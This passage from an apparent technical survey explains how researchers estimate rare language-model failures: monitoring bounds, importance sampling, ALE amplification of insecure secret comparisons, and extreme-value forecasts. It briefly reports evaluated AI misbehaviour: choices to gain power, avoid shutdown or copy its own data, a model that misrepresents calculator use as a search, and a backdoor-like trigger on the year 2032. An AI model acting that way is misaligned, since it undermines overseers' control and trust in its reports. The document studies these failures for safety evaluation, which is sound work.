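False alarms from the detector matter more, because many people want Thai characters in their answers, perhaps for a translation. If the detector recognises every corrupted answer but also wrongly flags one sound answer in 10,000, it adds 1,000 false flags a day, and the fault raises the daily total from about 1,010 to 1,100. The three-standard-deviation limit is about 1,105, so the control chart would probably need two or three days to detect the fault. At one wrong flag in 1,000, the daily total is about 10,000, and the fault's 90 extra failures are smaller than the ordinary variation of about 100. A CUSUM could still detect them if the false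 flags came at a perfectly steady rate, but a 1% increase in translation requests would raise the count by about as much as the fault does.

After an alarm, engineers must also find the cause. The flagged answers give them examples to reproduce, and it helps to know which model and platform the answers came from. With the corrupted output, the stray characters suggested a fault in the step that chooses tokens.

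Monitoring can bound the rate of a failure only if the failure leaves a sign that somebody measures. If a detector that catches every corrupted character flags nothing in 10 million answers, the rule of three limits the rate of such corruption to three in 10 million. That result doesn't limit how many of the answers were fluent but wrong, because the detector doesn't check for those errors.

Even a large effect can go unnoticed if nothing measures it. In July 2026, a new version of LiteLLM, software that relays requests to AI models, stopped reusing stored input for some Claude Code sessions. According to *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), every request still succeeded with a correct answer, but the affected customers' daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level. The only other sign was a count of tokens read from storage, and LiteLLM had no test or monitor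 for that count.

A chart also compares the present with a baseline, so it can't show a fault that was already there when the baseline began. The login defect was there from the first day, and it leaves no clear sign. It adds one rejection per million logins, while if 5% of users mistype their code, the same million logins produce 50,000 legitimate rejections, give or take about 220.

Grading a sample of 1,000 answers a day is still useful for failures that leave no sign. After 100 days without a failure, the sample supports an upper bound of three in 100,000 on the failure rate. This is about a hundred times looser than the detector's bound for a single day, but it covers every kind of failure that the graders can recognise.

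## Estimating how often a model writes an insecure comparison

Monitoring counts failures only after users have encountered them. To learn earlier how often a model makes a particular mistake, a developer can give it the same prompt many times and check every answer. Researchers call each complete answer a *rollout* (unrelated to the staged rollout of an update). If the mistake is rare, the developer must either generate a huge number of rollouts or make the mistake more common and then work back to its true rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) takes the second approach.

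### A comparison that leaks a secret

Their main example is a function that checks whether a secret supplied by a user, such as an access key, matches the expected one. The obvious Python code is `expected == supplied`. This comparison may stop at the first byte that differs, so a guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference may be able to work out the secret one byte at a time. For a secret of 16 random bytes, that takes at most 4,096 different guesses (each perhaps repeated many times to get a clear timing) instead of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸.

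The secure version, `hmac.compare_digest(expected, supplied)`, takes the same time no matter where the two values differ. Both versions return the same result for every input, so a test that checks only results can't distinguish them.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, by training it further on examples of the secure version. They then prompted it for the one missing expression in the function. A parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, flagged any plain comparison as a failure. The rate is therefore the number of failures per request.

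A sample of 2,000 rollouts from either the original or the fine-tuned model usually contained no failures. By the rule of three, both failure rates are then below 0.15%, which doesn't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand rollouts. Published safety evaluations often use far fewer. Reichherzer and colleagues cite one that found no cases of a particular kind of misconduct in 2,800 rollouts of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11%.

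### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* is the standard way to speed up such a count. The tester samples from a changed model that fails often, then reduces the weight of each failure according to how much more often the changed model produces it than the original does.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability under the model being tested | Probability under the changed model |
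|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99.99% | 50% |
| Insecure | 0.01% | 50% |

The changed model writes the insecure answer 5,000 times as often as the tested model, so each insecure answer from it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 1,000 rollouts contain 500 insecure answers, those answers count as 0.1 failures. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 10,000, the tested model's correct rate. Chance typically moves this estimate by about 3%. Counting the tested model's failures directly would take about ten million rollouts to be as precise.

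In this example, the tester needed to know the answer already to work out the weight. Real failures come in many spellings, and nobody can list them all. But anyone who can run the model can calculate the probability of one particular output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The tester can therefore weight each failing output separately. With *n* rollouts from the changed model, the estimated failure rate is

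(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) over the failing outputs *y*

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of output *y* under the model being tested and *q*(*y*) is its probability under the changed model.

This estimate is right on average, as long as the changed model has some chance of producing every output that the tested model can produce. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. In practice, that chance may be far too small for the estimate to be reliable. Suppose the tested model writes two insecure comparisons, `expected == supplied` once in 100,000 answers and `supplied == expected` nine times in 100,000. The changed model writes `expected == supplied` half the time but `supplied == expected` only once in a million.

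A batch of 1,000 rollouts from the changed model then has a 99.9% chance of containing no example of the second spelling. When it contains none, the estimate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. About one batch in 1,000 does contain an example, and because that single output has a weight of 90, the estimate jumps to about 9%, or 900 times the true rate. The average over a great many batches is correct, but almost every batch gives an estimate that is ten times too low, and the error can't be detected from the data in that batch.

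### Reversing the fine-tuning

ALE gets its changed model from the fine-tuning. Training made the insecure tokens less likely, so reversing that change and continuing in the same direction past the original model should make them common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* had introduced this technique in 2025 to find rare behaviours, but it did not estimate how rare they were.

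Let *M* be the original model and *N* the fine-tuned one. For each possible next token *u*, after the text written so far, the training changed the log-probability by some amount. Call the reverse of that change

*d*(*u*) = log *p*_M(*u*) − log *p*_N(*u*)

The amplified distribution adds a multiple of *d* to the original model's log-probabilities:

log *p*_α(*u*) = log *p*_M(*u*) + α *d*(*u*) − log *Z*

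Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the original, and positive values move further away from the fine-tuned model. To generate an output, software repeatedly runs both models, combines their probabilities and picks a token, so nobody has to train a third model.

Suppose a single token decides whether the answer is secure, and the original model picks the insecure one once in 1,000 times and the fine-tuned model once in 10,000. Each unit of α then multiplies the odds of the insecure token by about ten, so the failure rate rises from 0.1% at α = 0 to about 1% at α = 1, 9% at α = 2 and 50% at α = 3.

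### Choosing where to measure

In this example the logarithm of the failure rate follows an almost straight line while failures are rare, because each step multiplies the rate by about the same factor. As the rate approaches 100%, the line has to bend. A tester who measures the rate and the slope at one setting and extends the line back to the fine-tuned model gets these results:

| Setting α | Failure rate there | Estimate for the fine-tuned model (true rate: 1 in 10,000) |
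|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.04 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 91% | 3,200 in 10,000 |

The best setting is high enough to produce plenty of failures but still below the bend. Answers longer than one token may not follow a straight line at all, so a tester has to find the straight stretch by measurement.

Reichherzer and colleagues first did this by eye for the secret comparison. They measured the failure rate at α = 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 and fitted a line to the logarithms of those rates. The line, extended back to both models, came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts and used roughly 87 times fewer rollouts. They acknowledge that the agreement was partly luck, since the same line already failed two settings further up.

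Finding the straight stretch by labelling outputs at many settings can be expensive if a person has to read each output or a test has to run it. ALE uses unlabelled outputs instead, typically 128 per setting, and measures how far the amplified model has moved away from the original. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

*D*(α) = the average of log(*p*_α(*y*)/*p*_M(*y*)) over outputs *y* of the amplified model

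If amplification changed only how often the model fails, a tester could work out the original failure rate from *D* alone, without checking any outputs. For example, if the original model fails once in 1,000 times, *D* is about 2.8 when half of the amplified model's outputs fail. When all of them fail, each failing output is 1,000 times as likely as before, so *D* reaches its maximum of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A tester who saw *D* level off at 6.9 could therefore infer the original rate of one in 1,000.

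Real amplification also changes which insecure and which secure answers the model writes, and those changes add to *D*. The researchers therefore use only how the rate implied by *D* changes with α, not the rate itself. They look for stretches of at least three steps in α over which the logarithm of the implied rate rises steadily, then measure at the upper end of the highest such stretch. For the secret comparison this gave α = 4.5, the top of the range they had picked by eye.

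### A line from one batch

The researchers generated 1,024 new rollouts at α = 4.5, and the parser flagged 124 of them, a failure rate of 12.1%. Fitting the line also requires a slope, which normally takes measurements at two or more values of α. ALE gets the slope from the same 124 failures.

The failure rate at α is the sum of *p*_α(*y*) over all failing outputs *y*. Differentiating this sum and dividing by the sum itself gives the slope of the logarithm:

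*s* = the average of ∂ log *p*_α(*y*)/∂α over failing outputs

Each failing output counts in proportion to how often the amplified model writes it, so averaging over the failures in the batch estimates *s*. The derivative for one output is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes

*d*(*u*) − the average of *d* over all possible tokens at that point

with the average weighted by the amplified probabilities. A token adds to the slope if the fine-tuning suppressed it more than its alternatives. Software has already calculated all these probabilities to generate the outputs, so the slope needs no further rollouts.

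The estimated failure rate at another setting β is then

*P*(β) = *P*(α) × e^((β − α)*s*)

The same batch can be used for both models, with β = 0 for the original and β = −1 for the fine-tuned one. If the slope were 1.7, the estimates would be about one in 17,000 for the original and one in 95,000 for the fine-tuned model.

The effect of any error in the slope grows with the distance. The distance from α = 4.5 to α = −1 is 5.5 units, so a slope of 1.6 instead of 1.7 would raise the estimate for the fine-tuned model by 73%. A bend in the line causes a larger error, because its effect grows with the square of the distance. If the slope changes by up to 0.05 per unit of α, the estimate can be off by a factor of 2.1, even if the batch gave the slope exactly.

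The same failures also give an importance-sampling estimate:

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*_β(*y*)/*p*_α(*y*) over the failing outputs *y*

This reweighted estimate doesn't rely on a straight-line fit, but it can count only the kinds of failure that turned up in the batch. ALE reports the extrapolated rate and uses the reweighted one as a cross-check. It gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half of the batch fails, fewer than two outputs fail, or the slope isn't positive.

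### How close the estimates came

The researchers tested ALE on 41 targets, each being one model's failure rate on one prompt. To check the estimates, they counted failures directly in up to 200,000 rollouts per target. Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

For 29 of the targets, the model had to fill in a short expression, such as the secret comparison, choosing a random character for a password-reset code, or reading data from a stranger without running any code hidden in it. For the other 12, it had to write whole function bodies from CWEval, a benchmark that runs tests for both correct behaviour and security.

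For comparison, the researchers also tried reweighting at a setting chosen with labelled outputs, by a criterion from Angell and colleagues. A median error of 1.36 in this table means that a typical estimate was 1.36 times too high or too low:

| | ALE, extrapolated | ALE, reweighted | Reweighted, setting chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, short expressions | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
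| Median error, function bodies | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Labelled rollouts, short expressions | 14,300 | 14,300 | 56,100 |
| All rollouts, short expressions | 50,200 | 50,200 | 56,100 |

ALE needs about a quarter as many labels as this alternative for the short expressions, but it generates nearly as much text. Needing fewer labels helps a great deal when an expert does the labelling but matters little when a parser does it.

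It saves both compared with direct counting. When the researchers sampled directly with 1,024 rollouts per target, 30 of 49 short-expression targets showed no failure (this larger set includes targets with fewer than five failures in the full count). With only 64 labelled outputs from the amplified model, 35 of the 49 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three. The choice of setting mattered more than the number of labels. When the researchers measured one unit of α higher, only 6 of 35 estimates were within that range, much as the invented example would suggest.

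The direct counts are themselves uncertain. A target needed only five failures to qualify, and a count of five is compatible with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7. Chance variation in the counts may therefore explain some of the agreement as well as some of the disagreement.

The score of 37 out of 41 also leaves out a case in which ALE gave no estimate. In a function that fetches a web address, 698 of 1,024 amplified outputs failed, more than the limit of one half. Without that limit, the extrapolated rates for the two models would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the limit after they had the direct counts for this case, so it still needs testing on new cases.

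### Failures that amplification did not produce

Two of the four misses were short expressions and two were function bodies. The function bodies produced the worst reweighted estimates, because the same security mistake can occur in many different programs. The researchers checked how many of the failing programs from the direct count also appeared among the amplified failures. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two match.

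| Task and model | Direct count | Failing programs also seen under amplification | Extrapolated | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later model | 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Encryption, earlier model | 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| File conversion, after 8 training steps | 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File conversion, after 9 training steps | 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |

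In the first row, the amplified model failed 309 times in 1,024 rollouts, but none of its failing programs matched any of the 21 that the fine-tuned model had written. The reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low, and the rival method's estimate, which used a labelled search, was about 63 times too low. Nothing in either result indicated an error this large. The calculated 95% interval for ALE's reweighted estimate ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count. Such an interval is based on the variation among failures in the batch, so it can't account for failures missing from it.

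The extrapolated estimate in that row was only 31% too high, but two errors may have cancelled out. In the same batch, the estimate for the earlier model was five times too high, probably because the measurement was too close to the bend. A switch to other kinds of failure lowers an extrapolated estimate. Commenting on a similar method, a reader described a model that calls users a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. If amplification raises only the rate of "numbskull", extrapolation will give a rate of one insult in a million and miss the more common insult.

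The file-conversion task has a different problem, which is that its security test can fail code just for not catching an error. The function has to turn a YAML file, a common format for settings, into JSON. The insecure way uses a loader that can run code hidden in the file. All 13 failures in the direct counts for the two later models used the safe loader, but they didn't catch the error it raises when given a malicious file. None of these test results demonstrates a security hole, so the direct count of one in 10,000 measures how often the model fails this test, not how often it writes exploitable code.

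### Four other ways to make failures common

Several other groups published methods for the same problem in 2026. The methods differ mainly in how they make failures common and how they correct for this afterwards.

Angell and colleagues steer the model as it generates. They collect examples of safe and harmful answers, find the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets, and add that difference during generation. To keep the steered model close to the original, they may let it write only the first few tokens, or mix its probabilities with the original's. By reweighting the results, they estimated the rate of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. For example, they used 500 samples to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Unlike ALE, this method doesn't require a fine-tuned pair of models, but it does require examples of the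 behaviour.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. They label outputs at several blends, fit a line to the logarithm of the failure rate, and extend it to the original model. The factor of 30 in the title applies to distinguishing prompts that fail at least once in 100,000 rollouts from prompts that never fail, which is easier than estimating the rate itself. Reichherzer and colleagues compared a fit of this kind with ALE, using the same number of labels for each, and found a median error of 2.11 for the fit and 1.35 for ALE.

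The third method doesn't change the model's probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy those that look likely to end in a failure and drop some of the others. Suppose 1,000 half-written answers each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look likely to fail. The tester can continue 500 copies of those ten and 500 of the rest. The 500 copies share the ten answers' combined weight of 0.01, so each counts for 0.00002. If 50 of them fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

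The estimate is right on average no matter how the tester judges which beginnings are promising, but judging them poorly wastes samples. On a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries, the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as direct counting. A version that used only the toxicity score of the text so far did worse than direct counting. The method's main advantage is that testers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of a failure. In one such test, the best versions were within 3% of the reference rate, whereas two methods that sampled from a model altered to fit the old definition were about 60% off.

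Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model to produce the rare event, penalising it for drifting too far from the original, and then reweight the samples. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion, far lower than the others did. On GPT-2 Small (2019), for events rarer than one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the training. These gains are for a chosen word appearing in up to 50 tokens of text. The researchers could check such low rates because the model's next-token probabilities show how likely the word was at every point, even in texts where it never appears. For three chosen words in any order, the gain was at most 11-fold, and direct sampling used less computing for the more common combinations.

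Retraining doesn't solve the problem of missed failures either. Yang and colleagues note that a tester can't use the observed weights to confirm that the retrained model covers failures it hasn't produced.

### What a tester must have

ALE estimates the rate of a failure that someone has already thought of, and the estimate is only as good as the checker's ability to recognise it. The parser for the secret comparison looks for `==` or `!=` between the two secrets. It would presumably miss `all(a == b for a, b in zip(expected, supplied))`, which has a similar timing leak because it compares one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. Amplification can also help find errors, because a tester who reads the amplified outputs may notice insecure code that the checker missed.

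The method also requires two versions of the model with the same set of tokens, and the probability that each assigns to every possible next token. A developer has these for its own models, and anyone can get them for open-weight models, but a customer who receives only finished answers cannot. The difference between the two versions must also affect the failure's frequency. If nobody has trained the model against writing `if not issued` in a login check, there may be no change to reverse.

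All the evidence comes from fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The short expressions had a limit of 48 tokens, and a typical function body had between 17 and 56. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens for one change, which creates many more ways to fail and many more places where amplification can alter the text without causing a failure. The tests also didn't reach failure rates as low as one in a million. Counting even five failures directly at that rate would take about five million rollouts, so anyone who uses ALE at such rates has to rely on the line beyond the range the researchers could check.

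Finally, each estimate holds for one exact prompt. Some other methods, such as those compared in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), deal with rare inputs instead. Small changes in wording can change the estimate by far more than a factor of three. For one harmful question, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would comply about once in seven million times. They had another model reword the question in 25 ways, none meant to trick Llama, and the estimate for one version was about once in 700.

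## Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A failure rate measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate in use, where a model receives millions of differently worded prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a test of at most 1,000 prompts to try to predict how bad the worst prompts in use would be. They studied dangerous information and power-seeking choices in Claude models, not code. But their method needs only the probability of the behaviour for each prompt, so it could in principle apply to coding mistakes too.

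### Why the riskiest prompts matter most

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that one answer sampled from the model shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is an exact sentence, testers can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise they have to sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour. Either method can detect a one-in-a-thousand risk in a prompt whose first answer was harmless.

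If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ* and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

A few large values can dominate this result. Suppose 9,999 prompts each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a failure, and one prompt has a 20% chance. That prompt accounts for 99.5% of the expected failures, but a test of 100 prompts drawn at random from the 10,000 has a 99% chance of leaving it out. Jones and colleagues found the opposite in some cases, where no prompt was very risky but many small probabilities added up to a high overall risk.

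Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* meets or exceeds. Among *n* random prompts, at least one reaches *Q*(*n*) about 63% of the time, so *Q*(*n*) is a reasonable forecast of the largest elicitation probability among them. A test of 1,000 prompts can estimate *Q*(100) fairly well and *Q*(1,000) roughly, but estimating *Q*(*n*) for larger *n* requires extrapolation.

### From a thousand prompts to a million

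*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Engineers use it to estimate floods larger than any in a river's records. Its central theorem is that the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families for many different kinds of data. Jones and colleagues assumed that their data belonged to the Gumbel family, in which the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. They based this partly on an analogy with training, since trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, and a model's error falls in a regular way with more training.

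They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, and one half has 0.37. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption makes its logarithm a straight line at the top end:

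ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the forecast score for the riskiest of *n* prompts:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Because *a* is negative, every tenfold increase in prompts raises the score by the same amount.

In an invented example, a team tests 1,000 prompts that ask for login code and calculates the probability that the model writes a particular insecure line in response to each. The highest score is −2.4, the tenth highest is −2.8, and the top ten scores lie on a straight line. One prompt in 100 reaches −2.8 and one in 1,000 reaches −2.4, so the score rises by 0.4 for each tenfold increase in rarity. This means *a* is −5.76 and *b* is −20.7.

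| Number of prompts | Forecast score | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.4 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000,000 | −0.4 | 22% |

Sampling one answer per test prompt would almost certainly have shown no failures. The average elicitation probability in the test is about one in 41 million. If the line holds, the average over a million prompts is about one in 2.2 million, nearly 19 times higher, because the riskiest 100 of those prompts cause more than three-quarters of the expected failures. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one that risky.

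The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which ten points don't determine very precisely. If the score really rises by 0.3 per tenfold increase, the riskiest of a million prompts has a probability of 1.1%. If it rises by 0.5, the probability is 8.5%.

### How far off the forecasts were

For the misuse experiments, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which were 10 to 900 times the size of the test. They forecast overall risk for sets of up to 500,000 prompts. They compared their line with a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. The table converts each method's average error on a logarithmic scale into a factor.

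| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk level | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

A typical error of 47-fold is large, although 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. For a safety test, a forecast that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high.

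Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test. The probabilities in this experiment were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors.

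The other experiments used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model as, say, a medical or sales assistant. Claude chose between two actions, one of which gained it power, avoided a shutdown or copied its own data elsewhere. Forecasts for the riskiest system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no system prompt in the test raised the probability of the bad choice above 50%, the average error was 14 points.

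Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of how often each prompt produces any harmful answer. Using 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions as the test, they closely predicted how risky the worst of the other 70% would be. This was an easier task because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the test, and the random split left most questions with rewordings in both parts.

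### When sampling would show nothing

A model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer to the same input every time, so there is no elicitation probability to extrapolate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs would make such a model output a particular token. They used very small language models, with one to four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. To get reference rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then chose target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

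Two of their methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the bias the search introduces. A third can estimate the token's probability without finding such an input. It records the model's internal state on each run, splits every state into two parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. With 65,536 states, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

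Importance sampling did best and recombination second. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, barely beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods that don't search for inputs that produce the rare output. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into one of 2²⁵⁶ codes. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for that code's probability.

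### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

A method published in July 2026 in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tackles the same problem with *multilevel splitting*. Its score is the target token's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative until the token wins. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are rising levels of this score that end at zero, then

P(token wins) = P(score ≥ *L*₁) × P(score ≥ *L*₂, given *L*₁) × …

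Suppose the true probability is one in a billion. The tester starts with 1,000 random states and sets *L*₁ so that 100 of them reach it. The tester then copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, changes each copy slightly, and rejects any change that takes it below *L*₁. The tester sets *L*₂ so that the best 100 of the new states reach it. After nine steps the score reaches zero, and the estimate is (1/10)⁹. If the states at each level were independent, these 9,000 samples would give a standard error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match that.

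Replacing even one word of text can make the score jump, so the method instead changes the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It needs a distribution for those numbers, and the researchers fitted one with heavier tails than a bell curve. The estimate's accuracy depends on that fit, and some of the states it counts may not correspond to any real input.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

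According to the same study, the usual ways of scoring such estimates can mislead. The next table gives the penalty (lower is better) for three wrong estimates of a true rate of one in a billion, calculated with the study's formula and settings.

| Estimate | Squared error | New score, balanced | New score, strict on low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.9 | 6.7 |
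| Ten times too high | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 30 | 3,000 |

By squared error, an estimate of zero beats one that is ten times too high, although zero tells a developer that the failure can't happen. Wu and Hilton used a different penalty. With *p* as the true rate and *q* as the estimate, it is

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

This depends only on the ratio of the two, but it is infinite when *q* is zero, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite values by adjusting each method's outputs to fit the known true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

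The new score adds up the error between the estimate and the true rate, giving each point *t* in between a weight of

1/(*t* + ε)^α

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. An α of 1.5 penalizes high and low estimates about equally, while a larger α penalizes low ones more. With α at 2 and no ε, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's penalty.

The choice of α changes which method wins. Under the balanced score, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. Under the strict score, recombination won because it tends to overestimate. A team deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might prefer overestimates, but a team deciding which of many possible failures to investigate would waste effort on false leads. The rarest reference rates are also imprecise. At one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four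 hits, so the reference rate has a standard error of about 48%.

### When the tail does not continue smoothly

Extrapolating from the top ten scores assumes that the riskiest prompts in use continue the trend among the riskiest prompts in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this assumption in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050 prompts.

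Their analysis separates several sources of error. Chance affects the top scores. The standard way of fitting the line also makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The tail can also bend, making the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test happens to miss a rare kind of prompt, because the forecast is then too low.

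In the invented login example, suppose one prompt in 100,000 mentions an old software library, and the model then writes the insecure line half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the ten highest scores are the same as before. The forecast for a million prompts is then still about 0.5 failures, and the forecast probability of failure for the riskiest prompt is still 3.6%. But a million prompts would include about ten that mention the library, and those would cause five failures on average.

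No method of drawing the line can fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model so that its risk scores followed the line more closely. This reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, but they tested only the kinds of prompt covered in training.

A defect triggered by one exact input is the extreme case. The login function from the first section fails on the code 000000 and works on the other 999,999, so no input comes close to failing and there is no trend to extend. Splitting doesn't help either, because there are no intermediate levels. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The forecast may still work one step earlier, when a model writes the login function. Different prompts can make the model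 more or less likely to write the mistake `if not issued`, so the probability of the mistake can vary smoothly even though the finished function fails on only one code.

### When people start using the model differently

Jones and colleagues drew the test and the larger set from the same source, so their results don't cover changes in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on such changes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before OpenAI releases a model, they take real conversations with the previous model, let the new one write the next reply, and count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

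With recent conversations, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44, so prompts two or more years old gave less accurate but still useful predictions. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Most of that error came from differences between the replay and the real service. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

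These were ordinary changes between successive versions of one product, and the researchers warn that their results don't show what would happen if a model gained new abilities or tools that changed how people use it. Such a change could create combinations that no old conversation contains, much as an unusual mix of operating conditions exposed the defect in Microsoft's gateway. Replay also still counts failures directly, so it will probably miss very rare ones.

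### What has been tried on code

None of these studies forecast how often a model writes defective code. Three of Wu and Hilton's eight kinds of input used Python fragments in random order. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare, excessive use of computing resources by two frontier models and ten open-weight ones.

Williams and colleagues came closest, replaying about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the coding agent Codex. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict, so another model imitated the results of the unreleased model's commands. When the imitating model had a copy of the codebase, the original session and other aids, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real session 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Without the aids, the judge picked it 11.6% of the time.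 The researchers counted misaligned actions, not bugs, but a team could use the same replays to look for bugs if it had a reliable way to recognise them.

Wu and Hilton suggest counting code as buggy when GPT-4 is asked whether it contains bugs and outputs "yes". This defines the event precisely, but the estimate then includes GPT-4's false alarms, which could far outnumber the real bugs. The highest scores would probably belong to prompts whose correct answers GPT-4 tends to flag as buggy.

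A narrow check such as the parser for insecure comparisons largely avoids this problem for one kind of mistake. A team could use ALE to estimate the rate of that mistake on each of 1,000 prompts and then fit a line to the ten highest scores. The score compresses ALE's errors, so in the invented example an estimate three times too high would raise the top score only from −2.4 to −2.3. But if that were the only error and the line ran straight from the tenth-highest score to the top one, the forecast for the riskiest of a million prompts would still rise from 3.6% to about 11%.

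## An AI-written compiler checked by proof

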